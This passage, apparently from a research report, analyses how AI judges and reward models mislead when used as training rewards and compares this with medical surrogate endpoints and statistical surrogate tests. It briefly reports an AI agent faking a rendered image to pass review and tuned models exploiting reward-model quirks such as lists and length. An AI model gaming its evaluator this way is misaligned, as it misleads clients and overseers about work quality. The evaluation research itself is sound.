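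In another recent pipeline, an AI critic serves as the reward. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects well enough for a paying client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a loop in which a critic agent reviews each piece of work and the worker revises it until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. People graded the results. The Center also built an automated judge and set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, matching the human acceptance rate. That judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively.

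The Center for AI Safety attributes the overestimate to the judge's poor command of professional software. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge would notice this only by opening the 3D model. The loop may also have contributed, because a critic with the same weakness would have the worker fix only the faults that the judge can detect. The judge's scores were still useful for comparing models, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, even though the acceptance rates were far too high.

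### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues call it preference leakage when a judge overrates a model because the judge is related to the generator of that model's training data. They distinguish three kinds of relation: the generator and the judge are the same model, one descends from the other (through further training or by learning from its output), or both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

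To measure the effect, they gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. They started with versions of the smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because that training might have introduced another model's habits. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 questions).

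Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score for models i and j is

½ · [ (W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j) ]

For example, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge, but in only 36.8% with Gemini as the judge. The 55.1% win rate is 19.9% above the average of the two. With Gemini as the judge, Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons, which is 16.9% above its average across the two judges. The leakage score is 18.4%, the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%.

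Both judges saw the same answers, so answer quality cannot explain the difference. The judges must have picked different winners in at least 18% of comparisons, and they can't both be right about those, but the score does not show which was wrong.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores by kind of relation were:

| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
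|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Generator descends from judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Generator descends from judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant versions | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two rows on descent, a Mistral student wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model, so the judge's preferences passed through two rounds of imitation with little loss. Being from the same family mattered much less than having the same teacher. Part of the drop in the last row may be due to its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, being weaker models. Random verdicts pull every win rate toward 50%, which lowers the leakage score whether or not a judge favors a particular model.

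When generator and judge were the same model, the score depended heavily on which two models were paired. The Llama and Gemini pair averaged 16.4% with Mistral students and 21.9% with Qwen students, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair averaged −0.1% and 1.7%. A score near zero doesn't rule out favoritism, because if GPT-4o and Llama overrate the same kind of answer, their verdicts agree and the error cancels out.

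Style explains some of the leakage. The judges recognized their own students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier trained by Li and colleagues identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When they had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style with the same content, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% between GPT and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. The remaining leakage could come from traces of style that survived the rewriting, or from a preference for certain content. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on questions with more than one good answer, such as writing tasks.

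These students learned by imitation, but Li and colleagues also tested preference tuning, which uses only a judge's verdicts. They took a Mistral model that had learned from human-written examples and tuned it by DPO on pairs of existing answers that GPT-4o or Gemini had compared, much as the Allen Institute had tuned Tülu 2. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. Much of the difference is probably because a preference-tuned model is not trained on the judge's own prose. However, this experiment used a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers for the judge to score, so it could push the model further toward the judge's preferences.

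The leakage score uses no human labels, so it cannot distinguish favoritism from a correct preference for better answers. Li and colleagues used human labels in two smaller checks. In the first, three annotators compared students' answers to 100 questions. Relative to the annotators' verdicts, Gemini favored its own students most and Llama favored its own least. The second check used existing human-labeled comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. Li and colleagues calculated how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the answer they expected it to favor, minus how often it wrongly rejected that answer. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. It was 18.3 when GPT-4 was told to be impartial, and 7.3 after a correction estimated from similar held-out examples.

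This is better evidence of real favoritism, but the paper describes the comparisons in two ways. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. According to the appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the 17.8 points may measure GPT-4's preference for its own answers. The paper doesn't give the same figure for an unrelated judge, so a general bias, such as one toward longer answers, could also explain part of the 17.8 points.

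The effect on an actual leaderboard looks small. Among about 40 models that appear on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and LMArena, which uses human votes, AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did.

### Reward models with the same preference data

Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They used these models to choose the best of several summaries, then measured how often the chosen summary beat an ordinary one according to a larger reward model. At the largest size they tested, the chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% when they averaged the scores of five models from one pretraining run, and 90% when the five came from different pretraining runs.

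Reinforcement learning optimized the rewards more strongly. With a single reward model, and often with five from the same run, the larger model's score eventually fell while the training objective kept improving. With five from different runs, this happened only at the smallest size.

The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the others, so it was not an independent metric. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on this preference data, to compare the answers as well. Averaging also did better in PaLM 2's comparisons, but win rates fell as reinforcement learning moved the tuned model further from the original. The larger reward model had rated heavily tuned models more favorably than PaLM 2 did, which suggests that the preference data were themselves a source of shared error.

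Some faults survived averaging because all five reward models rewarded them. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the averaged reward, about half of the answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text, although people had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries or for more copying. Summaries tuned for factual consistency left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the outputs no longer resembled the preference data.

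### How often different models make the same mistake

Models from different developers also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%. Some agreement above these baselines is to be expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who fall for a trick question also tend to choose the same wrong answer.

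On the larger leaderboard, two models agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they shared a base architecture. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors even after accounting for these factors. Models from different companies can also be connected in ways that aren't public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

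Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that work, more capable models make more similar mistakes, and LLM judges show an "affinity bias" toward models like themselves.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The error in a model's measured accuracy is then

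judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

Suppose a judge answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, a model answers 60% correctly, and the judge marks the model's answer correct when it matches its own. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among the wrong answers, the judge understates the model's accuracy by 9 points. If the model instead misses every question the judge misses, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of them, the judge overstates the model's accuracy by 12 points. In the actual data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A related judge can therefore overstate a weak model's ability and miss progress once a model becomes better than the judge.

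### How much a panel of judges adds

Researchers often combine several LLM judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models classified whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges by the formula in the second section. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the mistakes on those pairs, a judge marked a contradiction where most people saw none. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat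 the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Other panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check labels for online shopping data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten judges with publicly available weights.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
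| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.21 | 3.5 |

In Kohli's main test, judges from different companies were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same company, at about 0.39 compared with 0.44. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and reached 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.9. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE*, at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, perhaps because some of its judges differed only in their prompt. Asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.46.

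A developer who tunes on GPT-4o's verdicts and evaluates with Claude therefore removes only part of the shared error. Panels can still be worth using, since the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members. But twenty-one votes for a tuned model are much weaker evidence than twenty-one independent votes would be.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

A judge's overall correlation with reference labels can overstate its ability to choose among answers to the same prompt, as it did for the GPT-5 judge in Landesberg's test, which the second section described. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the labels and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. The judge picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

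The judge could often tell answers apart even when it gave them the same score. When Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain that the judge captured rose from 21% to 61%. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, which made both scoring and direct comparison look better. Direct comparisons would make such a judge a better reward, but they would not remove errors it shares with the metric.

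The reference labels came with an earlier release of the data, and Landesberg used them as given. If a language model produced them, the judge and the labels might share errors, and these figures could overstate the judge's real ability to choose.

### Whether judges that agree are right

Related judges may agree because they are right. Accurate judges should agree more often than inaccurate ones, and a student that learned from a strong teacher may really write better answers. Kohli's results partly support this explanation. When the nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. Agreement is evidence of a correct answer, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

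Some of the apparent errors may also be defensible answers. Kohli compared the models with the majority view of annotators who often disagreed, so the models may share a reasonable reading that most annotators did not choose. But even on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Kim and colleagues used exam questions with fixed answers, which leave less room for interpretation. Mistakes in the answer key could still look like shared errors, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. This might partly explain why more accurate models seemed to share more errors.

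Bias is hardest to tell from sound judgment when a model judges its own work, because a strong model's work may deserve the preference. Comparing it with human work on the same task can help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 crammed a chart with too much information, while a human designer made a clean and simple one. A model that preferred its own chart in a case like this would be mistaken.

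Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this tendency and could make it worse.

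## Medical surrogate endpoints that misled, and some that held

Doctors have judged treatments by surrogate endpoints for decades, and researchers have often followed up with large trials that measured the outcome itself. In some of those trials, patients died more often on a drug that had improved the surrogate.

Researchers use surrogates mainly to save time and money. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming note in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials measuring how patients feel, function or survive take substantial resources. If 3% of patients die within ten months and a drug would prevent a quarter of these deaths, a trial would need about 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A drug can change heart rhythm within days, and a trial of that surrogate might need only a few dozen patients.

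Thomas Fleming and David DeMets classified the ways surrogates fail in a 1996 paper, and DeMets summarizes the scheme in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. A surrogate may not be on the causal path from disease to outcome, just as yellow fingers are associated with lung cancer but don't cause it. The disease may harm patients through several paths, while the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate. The treatment may work through a path that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate may be too insensitive to show the effect. Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. The scheme does not cover errors in measuring the surrogate.

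### Harms that the surrogate did not register

After a heart attack, many people have premature heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats save lives. The investigators enrolled people with at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They then looked for a drug that worked for each person, choosing among encainide, flecainide and moricizine at two doses each. By March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these people entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

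According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 people taking encainide or flecainide died during an average of ten months of follow-up, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events in the drug group and 9 in the placebo group.

The phase before randomization resembles best-of-n selection, which keeps the output with the highest reward. The investigators tried drugs and doses on each person and kept one that worked according to the heart recording. This made the trial the most favorable test of the surrogate, because each drug had already suppressed the abnormal beats in everyone assigned to take it. The placebo group had passed the same selection, so selection cannot explain the extra deaths among people who took a drug.

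Without a placebo group, suppressing premature beats would have appeared to reduce deaths. In CAST and its successor trial, the rate of arrhythmic death was 41% lower among people whose premature beats were easy to suppress than among people whose beats were hard to suppress, and still 34% lower after adjustment for other differences between them. Easy suppression was apparently a sign of a healthier heart, but the drugs used to suppress the beats raised the death rate, which makes CAST a standard example of the surrogate paradox.

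The investigators could not establish how the drugs killed people. A later analysis found extra deaths from shock after a new heart attack (11 with the drugs, 3 with placebo) as well as from arrhythmia, so the drugs may have made the heart less able to survive a loss of blood supply. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning of the extra deaths. In Fleming and DeMets's scheme, the drugs had harmful effects separate from their effect on premature beats. The premature beats may also have been only a sign of heart damage, not a cause of death.

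The closest measured counterpart in AI is an experiment by Kovacs and colleagues, in which the translations that MetricX-QE selected scored better on related metrics, but human raters judged them worse.

The drug torcetrapib improved two surrogates, HDL and LDL cholesterol. People with more HDL tend to have fewer heart attacks, and people with more LDL tend to have more. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher. The trial ended early. Because blocking CETP could change both HDL and LDL,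 the two improvements together were weaker evidence of benefit than two independent ones would have been.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt. The rise in blood pressure may not explain the harm, because the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that people whose pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. The investigators also considered aldosterone and the blocking of CETP itself as causes, but reached no conclusion. If aldosterone was responsible, the drug caused harm through an effect outside the disease process. HDL may also not be on the causal path, because dalcetrapib, a later CETP drug with much less effect on blood pressure, raised HDL without reducing cardiovascular events.

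The translations that MetricX selected in Kovacs and colleagues' experiment showed a similar mixture of effects, with better style but less accuracy.

### Treating toward a target

In other trials, doctors tried to bring a measurement to a target by repeatedly checking it and adjusting the dose over months or years. This loop is the closest medicine comes to training a model against a reward.

One such measurement is glycated hemoglobin (A1C), which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. People with type 2 diabetes and a higher A1C have more cardiovascular disease. In the ACCORD trial, 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes received either intensive treatment, which aimed for an A1C below 6.0%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) report in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* that the median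 A1C after a year was 6.4% with intensive treatment and 7.5% with standard treatment. The investigators stopped intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more people in that group had died (257, compared with 203 under standard treatment). Slightly fewer people on intensive treatment had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death (352, compared with 371), but that difference could be due to chance.

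The evidence is mostly against the obvious explanation that blood sugar fell too low. Severe low blood sugar was more common with intensive treatment, but NEJM Journal Watch notes that it accounted for few of the deaths. Riddle and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic relationships between A1C and all-cause mortality*, found that under intensive treatment the risk of death rose steadily as average A1C went from 6% to 9%. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only among people whose average A1C stayed above 7%.

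The extra deaths therefore seem to have been among people whose blood sugar stayed high despite intensive treatment. These people may have been sicker in ways the trial did not record, or the additional treatment may have harmed them without lowering their blood sugar much. The analysis cannot separate these explanations because the trial assigned blood sugar targets at random, but who reached them was not random. ACCORD's intensive treatment most likely fits Fleming and DeMets's category of treatments that have harmful effects of their own, although nobody has identified the effect.

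Trials of anemia treatment in kidney disease had similar results. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, so hemoglobin falls. Low hemoglobin goes with heart disease, and doctors widely prescribed synthetic forms of the hormone before large trials had established the best target. Teehan and Benz (2011), in *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, review three trials that compared targets:

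| Trial | Patients | Hemoglobin targets (g/dL) | Main cardiovascular outcome, higher vs. lower target | Other results of the higher target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE | 603 | 13–15 vs. 10.5–11.5 | 58 vs. 47 | Better physical function, earlier dialysis |
| CHOIR | 1,432 | 13.5 vs. 11.3 | 125 vs. 97 | Similar quality of life |
| TREAT | 4,038 | About 13 vs. placebo, with treatment below 9 | 632 vs. 602 | Fewer transfusions, more strokes |

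The two groups in each trial were nearly equal in size. The difference in the main cardiovascular outcome was statistically significant only in CHOIR, for which *Correction of anemia with epoetin alfa in chronic kidney disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports a 34% increase in risk. In TREAT, 101 people on the drug had strokes, compared with 53 on placebo (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009, *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease*). Teehan and Benz conclude that the hormone can spare patients transfusions and improve their quality of life, but that hemoglobin above 12 has no clear benefit and may harm them.

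Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, looked for the cause of the harm in CHOIR. More people in the high-target group missed their target and needed large doses, and both were associated with higher risk. Among people who reached their target, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk. The large doses may have caused the harm, but people who respond poorly to the hormone are given larger doses and may be sicker to begin with. The adjusted analysis did not show that dose explained the harm of the higher target. Like ACCORD, CHOIR most likely belongs in the scheme among treatments with effects of their own.

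In CAST, ACCORD and CHOIR, patients whose surrogate responded well did better than those whose surrogate did not, but the treatment aimed at that response did harm on average. The same could happen when a developer trains a generator's weights. Training changes the outputs, so their average quality can fall even if the tuned model's higher-scoring outputs are still its better ones. A researcher who validated the metric only on the tuned model's outputs would find a good correlation and miss the decline. None of the AI experiments described so far tested this directly. The closest case is the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, which ranked models much as people did but accepted more than twice as many projects from the newest models as people did.

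Correcting anemia moderately seems to help, and correcting it further does harm. Gao and colleagues had better measurements of a similar pattern, in which the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. The starting point can also matter. By GPT-4o's grades, tuning on HPS improved the smaller Janus-Pro generator but made the larger one less realistic.

### When the drug changes what the instrument reads

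Doctors use bone density to estimate fracture risk. The usual scanner sends X-rays of two energies through the body and calculates the bone's mineral content from how much of each is absorbed, assuming the mineral is a calcium compound. The osteoporosis drug strontium ranelate replaces some of the bone's calcium with strontium, which absorbs X-rays more strongly, so the scanner counts it as extra bone. Replacing 1% of the calcium atoms raises the density reading by about 10%.

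In a trial of 1,649 women that Pierre Meunier and colleagues published in 2004, spine density after three years was 14.4% higher with the drug than with placebo. Researchers usually estimate that about half of such a gain appears because strontium absorbs X-rays more strongly than calcium does. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on how much strontium the bone holds, which researchers have measured directly only in bone samples from a small number of women.

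This is medicine's closest match to a reward and a metric built on the same model. A second scanner of the same type makes the same assumption about calcium, even if another company built it, so it repeats the false part of the gain along with the real part. Fractures provide a check that does not depend on this assumption, and they show that the drug worked. Over three years, the risk of a new vertebral fracture was 41% lower than with placebo. (European regulators restricted the drug in 2014 because of heart risks, which no bone scan would have revealed.)

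The AI counterpart is CLIP guidance in GLIDE, where the pictures did fit their captions better but a second CLIP model exaggerated the gain.

Strontium ranelate doesn't fit any of Fleming and DeMets's four classes, because the error is in measuring the surrogate. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2017) treats measurement problems as a separate reason for failure and gives the cancer drug everolimus as a possible example. In a trial in advanced breast cancer, everolimus added 6.5 months to the time before the disease progressed or the patient died, but the trial did not show that patients lived longer. The review suggests that patients with severe side effects may have stopped being counted early. If these patients also had the most aggressive cancers, losing them would have made the drug look better. An AI evaluation could make a comparable error by leaving out outputs that the system failed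 to finish, but none of the studies above measured such an effect.

Fluoride's gain in bone density was largely real, unlike strontium's, but the surrogate still failed. In a trial with 202 postmenopausal women, all of whom also took calcium, fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thighbone. DeMets reports 163 vertebral fractures with fluoride and 136 with placebo, and 72 other fractures with fluoride and 24 with placebo. The usual explanation is that bone formed under fluoride has an abnormal structure and is weaker than ordinary bone of the same density, so fluoride changed the relation between density and strength. Someone who saw only the scans would have ranked fluoride far above strontium ranelate.

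The summaries that doubled in length in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments are a similar case. Their length was measured correctly, but the reward models had extrapolated a weak relation between length and quality well beyond the lengths of the summaries people had rated.

### When the surrogate hides a benefit

A surrogate can also make a good treatment look useless. In chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder, white blood cells cannot kill certain bacteria and fungi. A trial published in 1991 found that interferon gamma reduced serious infections by about 70%, yet tests of the patients' white blood cells showed no significant improvement. The drug evidently worked in a way these tests did not measure, which is the bypass in Fleming and DeMets's scheme.

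In a trial of tight blood sugar control that followed 1,441 people with diabetes for an average of six years, investigators used small bulges in the blood vessels of the retina as an early sign of eye damage. DeMets reports that these bulges at first tended to get worse under tight control, but that longer follow-up showed a clear reduction in visual impairment and in the need for laser surgery. The early sign did not predict a benefit that took years to appear. Blood sugar itself can be a good surrogate for one outcome and a misleading one for another, since lowering it protected the eyes in this trial but did not prolong life in ACCORD.

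Grounding DINO and ORM are insensitive in this way, since both mostly failed to detect artifacts in Hong and colleagues' test. A tuning method that only removed artifacts would raise either score only a little.

### Surrogates that held

Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, describes blood pressure as a well-accepted surrogate. Companies testing a new blood-pressure drug need only show that it lowers blood pressure, because earlier trials established that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. In SHEP, one of the trials Ellenberg cites, 4,736 people aged 60 or over took either a placebo or a treatment that began with a diuretic, and strokes were 36% less common with treatment.

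This evidence is strongest for the kinds of drug that such trials have tested. In the ALLHAT trial, doxazosin, which relaxes blood vessels by a different mechanism, lowered blood pressure by only 2 to 3 mm Hg less than a diuretic did, but people taking doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often. DeMets points out that success for one drug does not guarantee success for the next in its class, let alone for a different class.

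FID has a similar limit in image generation, since it is more reliable within one generator's training than between generators built in different ways.

In HIV, one surrogate worked better than another. The virus destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and people with fewer of them are more likely to develop AIDS. DeMets describes a trial that compared two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 people who could not tolerate the standard drug, AZT. After two months, the average change in CD4 count was 20 cells better with ddI, a statistically significant difference. Yet 100 people died in the ddI group and 88 in the ddC group, and almost equal numbers (157 and 152) developed AIDS or died. The difference in deaths could be chance, but the CD4 advantage clearly did not bring the expected protection. ddC may have helped in a way that CD4 counts do not measure, although we cannot tell from this trial.

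The evidence for viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was stronger. HIV disease begins with the virus, so a drug that keeps the virus from multiplying acts near the start of the causal path. In the late 1990s, researchers pooled data on more than 5,000 patients from several trials and found that larger early falls in viral load were associated with less progression to AIDS and fewer deaths, across drug regimens and stages of disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then accepted lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval. Viral load does not measure a drug's side effects, so trials have to record those separately.

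Among translation metrics, the closest to a surrogate that held is COMET for English to Czech and English to Russian. Even though Tower-v2 had used COMET to select its output, COMET agreed with human raters about the system on those two language pairs, but not on Japanese to Chinese.

### How approvals based on surrogates have fared

Under its accelerated approval program, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that many of these drugs never reach full approval after trials with clinical endpoints.

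A 2024 review by Ian Liu and colleagues followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs granted from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately. After more than five years, trials had confirmed a clinical benefit for 20 of the 46, less than half, even though regulators had judged the surrogates promising. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 to regular approval, in some cases based on another surrogate. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still waiting for a decision. Some of the drugs without a confirmed benefit may still work, since a trial can be too small or unfinished.

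Surrogates may also exaggerate benefits that are real. According to *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (2022), trials with a surrogate as the main outcome have reported treatment effects more than 40% larger than those in trials that measured outcomes patients care about. The 95% interval for this figure starts at 5%, so the true excess could be much smaller. The two groups of trials also tested different treatments, and adjustment can only partly correct for this.

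The same paper describes the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which the FDA approved in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar and A1C. About ten years passed before pooled trials and a six-year trial with 4,447 people showed no cardiovascular benefit, more hospital stays for heart failure and possibly more heart attacks. In 2010, European regulators suspended sales and the FDA restricted the drug's use, but the FDA later lifted the restrictions.

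Medical researchers have begun to use AI predictions as surrogates. Dean and colleagues consider a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model would score a patient's ECG before and after treatment, and the difference would stand in for the treatment's effect on heart failure. For this to work, treated patients' ECGs must resemble some that the model could have learned from, and a given ECG must indicate the same risk whether or not the patient was treated. Researchers can check the first condition by comparing the two sets of ECGs, but to check the second they must follow treated patients until the outcome is known.

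Preference tuning can violate both requirements. A tuned generator may produce pictures unlike any that annotators rated, and a feature that used to correlate with quality, such as vivid color, may stop doing so once the generator has learned to add it to every picture. Dean and colleagues have more confidence in AI that only automates an existing measurement. The FDA has accepted one such tool, AIM-MASH, for assessing liver disease in tissue samples from drug trials.

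## Tests of a surrogate within one experiment

In trials such as CAST, investigators could see that a surrogate had misled them because they also counted deaths. Statisticians test surrogates formally with the same kind of data, in which one experiment measures both the surrogate and the true endpoint. When these tests are applied to AI, preference tuning is the treatment, the metric is the surrogate and human judgment is the true endpoint. The experiment compares outputs from the untuned and tuned models, and every output has a metric score and a human rating.

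### Prentice's criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measurement that can replace the true endpoint in a test of whether a treatment has any effect. This requires that the treatment change the surrogate if and only if it changes the true endpoint.

Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four criteria for checking this. Let Z be 1 for a tuned output and 0 for an untuned one, S the score under test, and Q the quality as people judge it. The criteria are then:

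1. Tuning changes Q.
2. Tuning changes S.
3. S is related to Q.
4. Among outputs with the same S, tuned and untuned outputs have the same distribution of Q.

The last of these is Prentice's condition, and it is by far the hardest to meet. In general,

P(Q | Z) = Σₛ P(Q | S = s, Z) · P(S = s | Z)

Under the condition, the first factor on the right is the same for tuned and untuned outputs, so tuning can affect quality only by changing how often each score occurs. If the distribution of scores stays the same, so does quality, but a change in the distribution does not guarantee a change in quality. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed data in which a treatment moved many cases from the middle level of a three-level surrogate to the two ends. The surrogate's distribution changed a great deal, but the outcome did not change because the gains and losses canceled.

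Whether a measure meets Prentice's definition of a surrogate depends on which treatments the trial compares. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, researchers can validate an AI metric only for a particular kind of tuning.

The condition is especially hard for coarse surrogates to meet. Prentice considers using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer in place of death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis have the same risk. A similar problem would arise with a judge that only passes or fails images, because tuned images that pass would have to be exactly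 as good as untuned images that pass.

To test the condition, researchers fit a regression to the individual outputs:

Q = a + b·S + c·Z + d·S·Z

Here b is the slope of quality on the score among untuned outputs, c is the extra quality of a tuned output when S is zero, and d is the change in the slope due to tuning. Under Prentice's condition, c and d are both zero. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, test d first. If d is not significant, they drop that term and test c. A significant result at either step counts against the surrogate, but a nonsignificant result is weak evidence in its favor because tests based on few human ratings will seldom reject any metric.

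### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed to estimate how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − c/c₀

where c₀ is the effect of tuning on quality when the regression leaves out S. The proportion is 1 if adjusting for the score removes the whole effect and 0 if it removes none.

Freedman and colleagues used a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. Among men still at risk after the first year, 130 on the drug and 168 on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease. The drug's estimated effect on the log odds of these events was −0.26. It shrank to −0.13 when they adjusted for cholesterol levels measured after one year, so cholesterol explained 50% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 7% to 591%.

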